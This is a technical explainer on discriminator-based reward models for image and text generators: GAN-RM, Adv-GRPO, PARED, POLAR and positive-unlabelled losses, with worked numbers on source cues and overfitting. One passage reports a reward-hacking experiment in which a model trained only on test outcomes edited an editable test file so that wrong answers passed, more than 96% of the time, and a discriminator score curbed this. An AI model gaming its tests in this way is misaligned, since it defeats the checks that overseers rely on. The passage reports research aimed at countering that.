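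GAN-RM's safety experiment departs from the rule about matching prompts. Liu and colleagues contrasted the 15,690 safe images with 15,690 unsafe prompts, so the two groups differ sharply in subject. This is partly intended, because an image's subject is often what makes it unsafe. But it also means the discriminator could learn to reject a whole topic, including harmless pictures of it.

### How many samples, and how clean

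The number of samples needed depends on how much the discriminator has to learn. PARED's discriminator weighs only 44 terms, so 250 preferred responses per audience are workable. GAN-RM and Adv-GRPO also reduce what has to be learned, because they start from pretrained vision models and train mainly a small network on top.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* tested how the number of references affects DINO similarity, the cosine similarity between generated and reference images in the features of DINO, a vision model trained without labels. The base model scored 0.592. Training with 200, 500 and 1,000 references gave 0.621, 0.618 and 0.619, so 200 images did as well as 1,000 by this measure. The full method also scored 0.621.

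DINO similarity measures how closely the outputs resemble the references, not whether people prefer them. The discriminator in these experiments also used DINO features, so training optimised the generator for something close to the measure used to evaluate it. The result is good evidence that a small set can shift a generator towards a look, but weak evidence that it can convey everything a user cares about.

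PARED did better with more examples. Wiliński and colleagues trained policies from the same starting model, and the policies' win rate against that model was 64.6% with 500 responses and 72.1% with 4,000. The larger set also included more training prompts, so the gain may not come entirely from a better discriminator.

Small sets are most likely to fail on rare kinds of output. If 1% of the outputs a user would accept are of one kind, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them. With 500 samples the chance falls to 0.7%, though the expected five examples may still be too few to learn from.

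Even a large preferred set may not teach a generator every quality of its samples. When Damani and colleagues trained a generator on the discriminator's score alone, with 22,000 human bug fixes as the preferred set, it learned to make small edits as the programmers had, but it didn't get better at producing programs that passed their tests. They point out that the size of an edit is visible in every example, while correctness is only implicit.

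A set can also work even if some of its samples are bad. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues gave a model arithmetic puzzles and a test file that it could edit to make a wrong answer pass. They used demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which cheated this way. After SFT on the same demonstrations, a model trained on the test result alone cheated more than 96% of the time. Multiplying the test result by the discriminator's score cut this to 1%. This is probably because, once the policy cheated more often than the demonstrations did, the discriminator could use cheating to identify the policy's outputs, so cheating lowered the reward. This required retraining the discriminator as the policy changed.

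### Where human judgement still enters

None of these methods requires anyone to compare two outputs for the preferred set, but human judgement still influences the set, most obviously through the selection of samples. Damani and colleagues ranked Reddit stories by comment score and kept the high-scoring ones, so readers had in effect already rated them. CoProV2's division into safe and unsafe also supplies the judgement that GAN-RM's safety scorer is meant to learn.

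Human judgement can also enter the preferred set through the model that generated the samples. Developers commonly train chat models on human preference judgements, so GPT-5.1's answers very probably reflect a great many of them. The same may be true of Midjourney and Qwen-Image, although neither GAN-RM nor Adv-GRPO examines how its source model acquired its style. Midjourney at least has such judgements to train on, since the HPSv3 dataset includes choices made by its users. PARED adds a further judgement through its written instructions to GPT-5.1 on how to address adults and children.

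Preferences can enter more directly through a pretrained scorer. One version of Adv-GRPO starts from PickScore and fine-tunes its last two vision layers to separate references from generated images, so it depends on the preference labels PickScore was trained on. The version built on DINO doesn't use those labels, and neither does GAN-RM's discriminator, which uses CLIP features learned by matching images with captions.

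PARED gets its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, Gemma 3 27B, and these ratings provide much of the useful signal. When Wiliński and colleagues trained a policy on the average of the two ratings, without a preferred set, it beat the original model 72.4% of the time, about the same as PARED's 72.1%. The preferred set made a clearer difference when training started from an SFT model, where PARED won 85.8% of the time and the policy trained on the average won 73.8%.

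Several of these studies amount to distillation, or training one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger one. GAN-RM's image-quality experiment transfers Midjourney's look to Stable Diffusion, and Adv-GRPO's main experiments do the same with Qwen-Image. PARED and *Inverse-RLignment* transfer the behaviour of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4 to much smaller models. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrations are completions from frontier models rather than human data.

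In such a case, the developer collects no preference labels but probably benefits from labels someone else paid for. The approach also requires a better model to imitate, and the developer of the best available generator doesn't have one.

Using the stock footage, Reddit stories or human bug fixes is not distillation, and neither is the approach of Beltran-Velez and colleagues, whose preferred set is real images of the kind the generator was first trained on. They argue that preference labels mix realism with annotators' personal inclinations, and real images avoid that. But a reward model trained on such a set can learn only realism, not which realistic images a particular user likes.

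### Checks before training

The first step is to remove differences between the two groups of samples that are unrelated to quality. For images, a developer can convert both groups to the same file format, compression and resolution, and crop out borders, signatures and watermarks. For text, the developer can standardise the formatting and delete anything that only one group contains. Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing model wrote out its reasoning before the corrected code. The human examples contained no reasoning, so they removed it from the model's output before passing the output to the discriminator. When DeepSeek-V3.2's responses hit the length limit, Wiliński and colleagues regenerated them with a higher limit until they were complete, because an abrupt ending could otherwise have marked a response as preferred.

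Length is harder to standardise, because cutting a text short can ruin it. A developer can instead choose samples so that both groups have a similar spread of lengths. Leaving the lengths different is risky. When a policy was trained against a fixed version of PARED's discriminator, its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

Next, the developer checks whether trivial features still separate the groups. This involves training a simple classifier on measurements such as file size, brightness and colour saturation for images, or word count and number of headings for text. If the groups are the same size, accuracy near 50% on new samples suggests that these features don't separate them. In the watermark example, a classifier using only the presence of a watermark would reach 95%, and the developer would know what to remove. High accuracy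 shows which features the discriminator could use as a shortcut, so that the user can decide whether to allow it. A user who wants brighter images should expect brightness to separate the groups, so high accuracy isn't always a fault.

The developer should keep part of the preferred set out of training, to see whether the discriminator has merely memorised its examples. Samples that share a prompt should all go on the same side of the split. Wiliński and colleagues held out 20% of their demonstrations in this way and measured the AUC, the probability that a random preferred response scores higher than a random generator response. It was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children, so the discriminator had learned something general, but the scores of preferred and generator responses still overlapped. An AUC close to 1 would suggest either that the discriminator is using a cue to where each response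 came from, or that the generator can't produce responses like those in the preferred set.

Testing on held-out samples from the same source can't show whether a discriminator relies on a source cue, because those samples contain the cue too. The watermark classifier would also be right 95% of the time on new images. If the preferred set comes from several websites or writers, the developer can hold out all the samples from one of them. A discriminator that recognises the held-out samples has learned something the sources have in common, which is more likely to be what the user wants.

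### Making the positives with a fine-tuned generator

*Inverse-RLignment* deals with source cues by replacing the preferred samples. Sun and van der Schaar first fine-tune the generator on the preferred set, then train the discriminator with the fine-tuned generator's outputs as positives and the original generator's outputs as negatives. Both groups come from versions of the same model, which should have most habits in common.

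They compared this with two simpler designs that used GPT-4's responses as the positives. The first took its negatives from the original generator, and the second took them from the fine-tuned generator. They expected the second design to be the most vulnerable to source cues. Fine-tuning has already narrowed the gap in quality, so the remaining differences are more likely to concern which model wrote the response.

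In a test of the designs, each discriminator picked one of several responses from the fine-tuned generator, and publicly available reward models scored the picks. The discriminator trained on outputs from the two versions of the generator did best, matching or beating a reward model trained on human preference labels.

A second evaluation, with GPT-4 as the judge, gave more mixed results. On harmlessness, the responses the discriminator chose won 42.2% of comparisons against those the preference-trained model chose, lost 22.7%, and tied the rest. On helpfulness, they won 31.8% and lost 38.3%. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own.

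The remedy works only for cues that the generator doesn't learn during fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises the generator in the watermark example from 40% to 70% good images. If 5% of its images still have watermarks, the watermark no longer affects the score, and good images still score higher than bad ones, though the gap falls from 2.603 to 1.253. If the generator learns to put watermarks on 95% of its images, the watermark still changes the log-odds by 5.889, and the score is even less sensitive to quality, relative to the watermark, than with the original samples. A generator could easily learn a watermark or a favourite phrase, so the developer still has to clean the set first.

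The new discriminator also has different ideal log-odds, $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned generator and $\pi_0$ the original, so it rewards the changes that fine-tuning made. Using it to choose among the fine-tuned generator's outputs amplifies those changes. If fine-tuning failed to teach a quality of the preferred samples, the positives lack that quality and the score can't reward it.

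## Training the discriminator with generator outputs as negatives

The simplest way to train the discriminator is binary classification, with label 1 for every preferred sample and label 0 for every generator output. Some of the 0 labels are wrong, because the generator also produces good outputs. In the running example, 90% of the preferred set and 40% of the generator's outputs are good. With unlimited data, these wrong labels do no harm, because good outputs are still more common in the preferred set and so still score higher. But with only a few hundred samples, a large network can memorise each sample's label, so most designs keep the trained part of the discriminator small.

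### The GAN-RM recipe

Liu and colleagues first generate as many images as there are preferred ones, each from a different prompt. With 500 preferred images, this gives 1,000 training examples.

Next, CLIP's vision model splits each image into 49 patches and returns 50 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each patch and one for the whole image. GAN-RM joins the whole-image vector to the average of all 50, which gives 1,536 numbers per image. CLIP stays frozen, so a developer can encode each image once and train on the stored vectors, which takes very little computing power.

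A small neural network, a multilayer perceptron, turns these numbers into a score. Its first layer expands them to 2,304 and its second reduces them back to 1,536. Each layer is followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and batch normalisation, which rescales each number by its mean and spread across the current batch. Between the two layers, dropout sets a random fifth of the numbers to zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training data. The network then adds the original CLIP vector to the result, so the two layers only have to learn a correction to it. The final layer has two outputs, one per group. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a sigmoid, which fits this layout if its input is the difference between the two outputs.

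Training minimises the binary cross-entropy over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, where $t$ is the label of image $y$ and $D(y)$ is its score:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{D}}\big[t\log D(y) + (1-t)\log(1-D(y))\big]$$

A preferred image that scores 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.303. Each batch should contain both preferred and generated images. If they came in separate batches, batch normalisation would remove much of the difference that the network has to learn.

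The paper lists one set of training settings: the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a batch size of 8 with gradients accumulated over two batches, and 500 warm-up steps. It doesn't specify whether they apply to the discriminator or to the later fine-tuning of the generator, and they would be odd for a discriminator. At 16 images per update, one pass through 1,000 images takes 63 updates, so the warm-up would last about eight passes. *The Image as Its Own Reward* trains the new part of its discriminator at $10^{-4}$, a thousand times higher and a more sensible starting point.

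GAN-RM leaves out the prompt, so a developer who wants the reward to reflect it has to add a separate score, such as the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the image and the prompt.

For video, Liu and colleagues replace CLIP with ViCLIP, a similar model for video clips, and train the same kind of network on its features.

### Rank-based bootstrapping

After this first round of training, Liu and colleagues enlarge the dataset using the discriminator's own scores. They generate images for more prompts, score them, and add the M highest-scoring images and M lower-scoring ones. The lower-scoring images get label 0. A high-scoring image at rank $r$ gets a soft label between 0 and 1:

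$$t = e^{-\alpha r}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the labels fall with rank. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the image at rank 1 gets a label of 0.90, the one at rank 10 gets 0.37, and the one at rank 50 gets 0.007. The developer then trains the discriminator on both the original and added images.

The cross-entropy formula works with soft labels without changes. A label of 0.37 pulls an image's score towards 0.37, from above or below. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every image from rank 7 down has a label under one half, so it counts more as a negative than as a positive. At this $\alpha$, the labels add up to less than 9.6 however large M is, so the step adds the equivalent of fewer than ten preferred images. The paper gives no values for M or $\alpha$, although the result depends heavily on them.

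Suppose the developer starts with 100 preferred and 100 generated images from the running example, and the first discriminator is accurate, so the 50 top-scoring images it adds are all good and the 50 lower-scoring ones are all bad. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the ideal gap in log-odds between good and bad images grows from 2.603 to 3.330. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it grows only to 2.609. The bad images score lower than before, but the good ones do too, because most of the added good images have labels near zero.

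Bootstrapping can also reinforce a mistake. In the watermark example, 5% of the generator's images have a watermark, and the discriminator ranks them above all the others. Among 200 new images, the ten with watermarks therefore rank highest, even though six of them are bad. At $\alpha = 0.1$, those six get labels from 0.37 to 0.61, while the best image without a watermark gets 0.33. The second round of training therefore pushes the discriminator further toward rewarding watermarks.

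The method has two advantages. It trains the discriminator on many more of the generator's outputs, which are what the discriminator will later have to score. It also gives partial credit to the outputs that look best, instead of treating every generator output as a negative.

Liu and colleagues compared bootstrapping with three alternatives: a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), an average of several checkpoints, and a vote among several checkpoints. They used each version to select images, then scored those images with reward models trained on preference labels.

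| Discriminator | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single checkpoint | 0.048 | 19.612 | 0.280 |
| Average of checkpoints | 0.067 | 19.624 | 0.280 |
| Vote among checkpoints | 0.063 | 19.618 | 0.281 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.071 | 19.651 | 0.282 |

Bootstrapping scores highest in every column, but by very little. In the paper's main results, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores −0.040 on ImageReward without selection, so a single checkpoint already achieves about four-fifths of bootstrapping's gain. ImageReward is a Bradley-Terry model, so the 0.023 gap between the single checkpoint and bootstrapping means that people would prefer the bootstrapped choice about 50.6% of the time. Bootstrapping leads averaging by only 0.004, and the paper reports no margin of error. Bootstrapping also trains on more images than the alternatives, so its gain could come from the extra data rather than the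 soft labels.

The same comparison reports FID, which measures how far a set of images is from a reference set, and CLIPScore, which measures how well images fit their prompts. Neither can be compared with the main results table because the scales differ. FID is about 14 here and about 68 in the main results, and CLIPScore is about 0.06 here and 0.70 in the main results. Within this comparison, bootstrapping has the best FID and the worst CLIPScore, again by small margins.

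A developer with little time could reasonably skip bootstrapping and average a few checkpoints instead, because averaging requires no new images and no choice of M or $\alpha$.

### Adv-GRPO's patches and hinge loss

Adv-GRPO also trains a small classifier, known as a head, on frozen features. Its features come from DINOv2, a version of the DINO vision model, and the head scores parts of the image separately as well as the whole. The same head $h$ is applied to the vector for the whole image, $f_{\text{whole}}$, and to the vectors $f_j$ for a random set $S$ of $n$ patches. The reward combines the results in a ratio of 7 to 3:

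$$R(y) = 0.7\,h(f_{\text{whole}}) + 0.3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S} h(f_j)$$

An image that scores 0.8 as a whole and −0.2 on its patches gets a combined score of 0.50. One that scores 0.5 as a whole and 0.6 on its patches gets 0.53, so good detail can make up for a somewhat lower score on the whole image.

GAN-RM averages the patch vectors before passing them to its network, so one blurred patch changes the average only slightly. Adv-GRPO's head learns from individual patches, so it can learn such flaws more easily. Each reference image also supplies many patches to train on, which helps when the reference set is small. But traces of file compression or of a particular generator's rendering often show up in small areas, so scoring patches can also make these cues to an image's source easier to find. Because the patches are chosen at random, the same image can get slightly different rewards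 each time it is scored.

Patches may not be essential. *The Image as Its Own Reward* also tried SigLIP, another pretrained vision model, using only a vector for the whole image. The sample images were again better than the base model's, but the paper doesn't compare the two versions numerically.

The DINO version trains its head with a hinge loss instead of cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\max(0,\,1-h(y))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\max(0,\,1+h(y))\big]$$

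Here $p$ is the distribution of reference images and $q$ is the distribution of generated images. The method computes this loss once for whole images and once for patches and combines the two in the same 7 to 3 ratio.

The hinge loss is zero for a reference image that scores 1 or more and for a generated image that scores −1 or less. With cross-entropy, a reference image with log-odds of 2 still adds 0.127 to the loss, and raising its score always reduces that amount. If the network can separate the two groups perfectly, as it often can with a few hundred samples, cross-entropy keeps pushing the scores apart, while the hinge loss stops doing so once every sample reaches its margin.

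However, a hinge score doesn't estimate the density ratio. For an output with probability $p$ under the reference distribution and $q$ under the generator, the loss for a score $h$ between −1 and 1 is $p(1-h)+q(1+h)$. This is linear in $h$, so the minimum is at +1 if $p$ is larger and at −1 if $q$ is larger. The ideal hinge discriminator therefore gives the same score to an output that is twice as common among the reference images as among the generator's outputs and to one that is ten times as common. It would still rank good above bad in the running example, but it couldn't rank several grades of good output.

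A small head on frozen features can't fit such a sharp step, so real scores vary more gradually. But the earlier results about which policy reinforcement learning produces at a given $\beta$ assume that the score is the log-odds, so they don't carry over to a hinge score.

Adv-GRPO updates the head ten times for every generator update to keep up with the generator's changing outputs. The PickScore version uses cross-entropy, and its learning rate is much lower, $5\times10^{-6}$, because it adjusts layers that are already trained. This version can still respond to the prompt because PickScore compares an image with its prompt, whereas the DINO head receives only the image.

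### PARED's readable weights

PARED's discriminator takes eight numbers per response instead of the text. Two are Gemma's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, each on a scale from 1 to 10 and divided by 10. The third is the response's length in tokens, divided by 2,048. The other five are topic proportions from latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. Wiliński and colleagues fit the topics once, on the demonstrations and the initial policy's responses, and keep them fixed so that each proportion refers to the same topic throughout training.

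With $z_1,\dots,z_8$ for the eight numbers, the discriminator is

$$D(y) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i\le j} w_{ij}\,z_i z_j\Big)$$

The discriminator has 8 weights for the features, 8 for their squares and 28 for products of two different features, plus the constant $b$. A penalty on the squared weights keeps them from growing too large. Fitting this model is a convex problem with a single best solution, so two developers with the same data get the same discriminator, which isn't guaranteed with neural networks. PARED fits one discriminator for adults and another for children, so the same feature can count differently for each audience.

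A developer can read these weights, though not one at a time. In the experiment where responses grew much longer, the weight on length was +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, which suggests that the reward for length was greater for children. But length also appears in the squared term and in the products, so its full effect depends on the other features:

| Term | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
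| Length | +2.57 | +3.75 |
| Length squared | +2.75 | +0.88 |
| Length × helpfulness | −1.78 | −4.52 |
| Length × harmlessness | +2.68 | +4.32 |

The demonstrations average 532 tokens. If a response of that length is rated 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, adding 100 tokens raises the log-odds by roughly 0.24 for adults and 0.22 for children, leaving out the topic terms. The increase is slightly smaller for children even though the weight on length is larger for them. In both cases, the policy gets more reward for writing more.

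The weight on helpfulness shows how much Gemma's helpfulness rating counts toward PARED's score, but not what the rating is based on. If Gemma overrates confident answers, PARED's score will contain the same error, and readers can't detect it from the weights.

### How powerful the discriminator should be

| Method | Input to the trained part | What training adjusts | Does the prompt affect the score? |
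|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-RM | Frozen CLIP features | About 7.1 million weights | No |
| Adv-GRPO with DINO | Frozen DINOv2 features | A small head | No |
| PARED | Eight named features | 44 weights and a constant | Yes, through the two ratings |

Based on its layer sizes, GAN-RM has about 7,000 adjustable weights per image when trained on 1,000 images, whereas PARED has dozens of responses per weight.

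A more powerful discriminator can use more of the differences between the preferred samples and the generator outputs, including ones unrelated to quality. This may be why the discriminator that Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained from scratch did worst.

The source of the responses can matter even when a discriminator uses only eight features. Wiliński and colleagues' discriminators separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's responses with an AUC of 0.875 over both audiences. In a control, GPT-5.1 wrote both groups, one with the demonstration instructions and one with a neutral prompt, and the AUC fell to 0.676. Since chance is 0.5, about half of the separation disappeared. Some of that half may have come from a difference in quality, since GPT-5.1 is probably the better writer, but some probably came from style. A developer can run this control whenever the model that wrote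 the preferred samples can also be used to generate ordinary outputs.

A weak discriminator has the opposite problem, because it can't reward what its input leaves out. A factual error affects PARED's score only if it lowers one of Gemma's ratings or happens to change the length or topic. GAN-RM has a less obvious limitation with small details. Its 50 vectors per image match a standard version of CLIP that shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into patches 32 pixels wide. SDXL produces images 1,024 pixels wide, so a hand 100 pixels across shrinks to 22, less than the width of one patch. Even if a user fills the preferred set with well-drawn hands, the discriminator may barely detect them.

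A simple discriminator can still rely on source cues if its features reveal them. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted one on only length and the five topics, its scores on held-out responses correlated with length at 0.94 for adults and 0.92 for children. It had fewer weights than the full model, but without the ratings it had little to use except length. Removing a suspicious feature is often more effective than simplifying the model. When they removed length and kept the ratings, a fixed discriminator trained policies about as well as one they refitted throughout.

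The right capacity also depends on the number of samples. Liu and colleagues trained GAN-RM with 50, 250 and 500 preferred images and used each version to pick the best of ten images. The FID was 68.94, 68.51 and 68.50, compared with 72.06 without selection, so 50 images gave almost nine-tenths of the improvement. Pretrained features make such small sets workable. However, FID measured closeness to JourneyDB, the source of the preferred images, so, like DINO similarity, it mostly reflects how well the selected images match the general look of the preferred ones.

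A developer can start with a linear classifier on frozen features and add layers only if they help. A good way to check is to see whether the bigger network agrees more often with a person about which of two generator outputs is better. A few dozen such comparisons will reveal a large difference. This is a better test than accuracy at telling preferred samples from generator outputs, because the bigger network's extra accuracy may come from cues about where a sample came from.

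### Recognising overfitting

A discriminator overfits when it learns the particular samples in the preferred set instead of what they have in common. Training accuracy can't be used to detect this because it keeps rising. Overfitting shows up when scores fall for held-out preferred samples but hold steady for those used in training.

The ideal discriminator in the running example gives preferred images an average score of 0.637 and generated images 0.363, whether or not they were in the training data. An overfitted run might look like this, with invented figures:

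| Passes through the data | Preferred, in training | Preferred, held out | Generated, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The developer should keep the version from around the tenth pass. By the fortieth, the network has memorised its training images and gives low scores to most others, including ones the user likes. Its scores for new outputs, which a reward model has to rank, then depend largely on accidental resemblances to particular training images.

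The discriminator is especially likely to overfit to the preferred samples if the developer keeps adding new generator outputs as negatives while the preferred set stays the same. With too many negatives to memorise, the network can instead memorise 500 positives and give everything else a low score. The next section describes the non-negative PU loss, which limits a similar kind of overfitting.

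Small fluctuations in the held-out scores don't matter. With 100 held-out images, the average in the running example has a standard error of about 0.016, so a change of 0.02 could easily be chance, while a fall from 0.62 to 0.40 could not. A developer with only 50 preferred samples can instead divide them into five parts, train five discriminators that each leave out a different part, and combine the held-out scores.

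The usual remedies for overfitting are to stop training earlier, increase dropout, penalise large weights or use a smaller network. It also helps never to score outputs that served as training negatives. The discriminator may have memorised their zero labels, so it can score a good output from the training set below a mediocre new one. DPO pairs built with the discriminator should therefore use newly generated outputs.

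### POLAR, a discriminator that keeps some labels

A large network trained from scratch on a few hundred samples can't learn what distinguishes one kind of writing from another. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu et al., 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that first trains a language model to make this distinction on a huge amount of unlabelled text, and only then uses human judgements.

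Most discriminators learn one fixed preferred set. POLAR's network instead takes a prompt, a reference and a candidate response as input, and scores how well the candidate matches the reference. The same network can therefore be used for many targets by changing the reference.

In pretraining, one language model writes two continuations of a text, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a different model writes a third, $b$. With $a_1$ as the reference, the network learns to score $a_2$ above $b$:

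$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)\Big]$$

This stage needs no human judgment, because the label depends only on which model wrote each text. Dou and colleagues drew the texts from 184 models, including 78 intermediate checkpoints of a single model, and trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. They found that the sampling temperature, which controls how random the models' outputs are, had to be moderate. If it was too low, the texts differed too little to learn from, and if it was too high, they no longer represented the models well.

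This pretraining teaches the network to rely on source cues, here the habits of wording that identify a model, which the other methods are designed to avoid. The second stage teaches the network which differences matter to people. For each prompt, one model writes three responses and annotators rank them. The best response becomes the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best above the worst. Because all three responses come from the same model, the network can't use authorship to predict the ranking.

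To find out what each part contributes, Dou and colleagues used several versions of the reward model to train InternLM3-8B, a language model that averaged 56.49 on 20 benchmarks beforehand. The table gives its average after training:

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full POLAR | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| No pretraining | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| No pretraining and no reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |

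For the larger model, pretraining accounts for 2.42 points of a 6.69-point gain, and the reference accounts for another 1.03. The versions without pretraining were competitive at predicting which responses people prefer, so much of the difference would not have shown up on that test alone. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references left the average at 56.44, which suggests the gain came from how POLAR used the references, not just from having them.

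POLAR still needs preference labels because its second stage depends on human rankings. It also needs a reference for each prompt it scores, whereas GAN-RM can score an image for a prompt that nobody has answered before. Dou and colleagues list the cost of producing references as a limitation. In early trials, a reference from a different prompt with similar reasoning sometimes worked too, but they haven't tested this systematically.

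## Treating generator outputs as unlabelled instead of negative

In the running example, 40% of the generator's outputs are good, so labelling every output 0 mislabels those 40%. The share of wrong labels grows as the generator improves. Once 80% of its outputs are good, most of the 0 labels are wrong, and quality does little to distinguish the outputs from the preferred samples. A flexible network can still lower its loss by using the remaining differences, such as lighting, a watermark or the quirks of 500 particular images.

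Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning treats the preferred samples as known positives and the generator's outputs as an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives, instead of labelling every output 0. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) applied it to the discriminator in GAIL, a method that learns from an expert's behaviour. They argued that the discriminator should separate success from failure, whether the expert or the learner produced the behaviour, because an improving learner will sometimes succeed.

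### The PU risk

The PU loss needs one extra number, the class prior η, which is the share of the unlabelled pool that is in truth positive. If someone had sorted the pool, the developer could minimise the ordinary classification risk, or average loss:

$$R = \eta\,R^{+}_{\text{pos}} + (1-\eta)\,R^{-}_{\text{neg}}$$

The superscript shows which label the loss assumes, and the subscript shows which samples it averages over. With cross-entropy, the loss for the label "positive" is $-\log D$ and the loss for "negative" is $-\log(1-D)$. The first term is easy to estimate from the preferred set, but estimating the second requires known negatives, which the developer doesn't have.

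The unlabelled pool makes up for this. A share η of it is positive and the rest is negative, so its average loss for the label "negative" is a weighted average of the two:

$$R^{-}_{\text{unl}} = \eta\,R^{-}_{\text{pos}} + (1-\eta)\,R^{-}_{\text{neg}}$$

Rearranging gives the missing term:

$$(1-\eta)\,R^{-}_{\text{neg}} = R^{-}_{\text{unl}} - \eta\,R^{-}_{\text{pos}}$$

All three risks, including the one for the positives, are losses computed with the label "negative". Suppose the positives in the pool have an average loss of 1.0, the negatives have an average loss of 0.2, and η is 0.4. The pool's average loss is then 0.52. Subtracting 0.4 × 1.0 leaves 0.12, which is the negatives' contribution (0.6 × 0.2). The developer can calculate this without knowing which outputs are negatives.

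Substituting it into the first formula gives the PU risk:

$$R_{\text{PU}} = \eta\,R^{+}_{\text{pos}} + R^{-}_{\text{unl}} - \eta\,R^{-}_{\text{pos}}$$

### When the estimated loss goes below zero

The subtraction works on average over unlimited data, but in training the formula's positives are the few hundred preferred samples, which a large network can memorise.

Suppose that in one batch the average loss for the label "negative" is 0.50 on generator outputs and 1.5 on preferred samples, with η = 0.4. The estimated contribution of the negatives is

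$$0.50 - 0.4\times 1.5 = -0.10$$

If 40% of the outputs scored like the preferred samples, they would add 0.60 to the pool's average cross-entropy. That average is only 0.50, so the other outputs would have to contribute −0.10, which is impossible because cross-entropy is never negative. The discriminator is probably scoring the preferred samples higher than equally good outputs because it recognises those samples or their source, but an unlucky batch or too high a value of η can produce the same result.

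Without a correction, training makes this worse. As the scores of the preferred samples approach 1, the subtracted term grows without limit, so the network can keep lowering its loss by memorising them. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017), identified this problem in flexible models and proposed a clipped version:

$$\tilde R_{\text{PU}} = \eta\,R^{+}_{\text{pos}} + \max\big(0,\; R^{-}_{\text{unl}} - \eta\,R^{-}_{\text{pos}}\big)$$

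Clipping changes the −0.10 in the batch above to zero. If every preferred sample in the batch has the same score, that score is 0.777, and the first term is 0.101. The total loss is therefore 0.101 with clipping and 0.001 without it. With clipping, lowering the scores of generator outputs further no longer reduces the loss.

A network can still memorise the training data despite clipping, because scoring every preferred sample 1 and every generator output 0 gives a clipped loss of zero. Clipping does change how the network trains. When the difference is negative, Kiryo and colleagues' training routine reverses the update, raising the scores of generator outputs and lowering those of preferred samples. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) warns that the estimate can still fall far below zero with newer methods.

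### What the correction changes

With unlimited data, the PU loss teaches the discriminator nothing new about the order of outputs. Minimising it separately at each output gives

$$D_{\text{PU}}(y) = \frac{\eta\,p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p$ is again the preferred distribution and $q$ the generator's. This is the probability that an output is positive. It rises with the density ratio $p/q$, as the ordinary discriminator's score does, so both rank outputs identically.

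The advantage must come from limited data, where the correction discourages overfitting, and from the scale of the reward. With η = 0.4, the corrected discriminator gives good outputs in the running example a score of 0.90 and bad ones 0.067, while the ordinary discriminator gives them 0.692 and 0.143. The next table shows the resulting gap in reward between good and bad outputs, and the share of good outputs after reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1.

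| Reward | Ordinary gap | PU gap | Good share, ordinary | Good share, PU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.603 | 4.836 | 90.0% | 98.8% |
| $\log D$ | 1.578 | 2.603 | 76.4% | 90.0% |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.025 | 2.234 | 65.0% | 86.2% |
| $D$ | 0.549 | 0.833 | 53.6% | 60.5% |

With a PU discriminator, $\log D$ is the log density ratio plus a constant, so it plays the same role as an ordinary discriminator's log-odds. A developer who switches to the PU loss should therefore also replace the log-odds with $\log D$. Keeping the log-odds would nearly double the gap and strengthen the reward for any source cue as well as for quality.

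η doesn't affect the gap in $\log D$, because it only adds a constant, but it does affect the other gaps. For example, halving η to 0.2 cuts the gap in $-\log(1-D)$ from 2.234 to 0.564.

### The assumption about good outputs

The derivation assumes that the positives in the pool have the same distribution as the preferred set. In other words, the generator's distribution must split into two parts:

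$$q(y) = \eta\,p(y) + (1-\eta)\,n(y)$$

where $n$ is the distribution of the negatives. Since $n$ can't be less than zero, $\eta\,p(y)$ can't exceed $q(y)$ for any output, which puts a limit on η:

$$\eta \le \min_y \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

In the running example, $q/p$ is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.444 for good outputs and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for bad ones, so η can be at most 0.444. This limit is slightly higher than the 40% of outputs that are good because "positive" here means "distributed like the preferred set", and 10% of the preferred set is bad.

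The watermark example breaks the assumption. Good images with a watermark make up 85.5% of the preferred set but only 2% of the generator's outputs, so η can be at most 0.023. Good images make up 40% of the generator's outputs, but most of them lack the watermark that most preferred images have.

Setting η to 0.4 anyway still gives a low score to good images without a watermark. The formula $\eta p/q$ assigns 0.047 to such an image and 1.27, which isn't a valid probability, to a bad image with a watermark. Any η above the limit also lets a discriminator bring the clipped loss arbitrarily close to zero by scoring everything near 1. Training usually stops well before the loss gets that low, but what the network has learned by then depends more on its design and training than on the user's taste.

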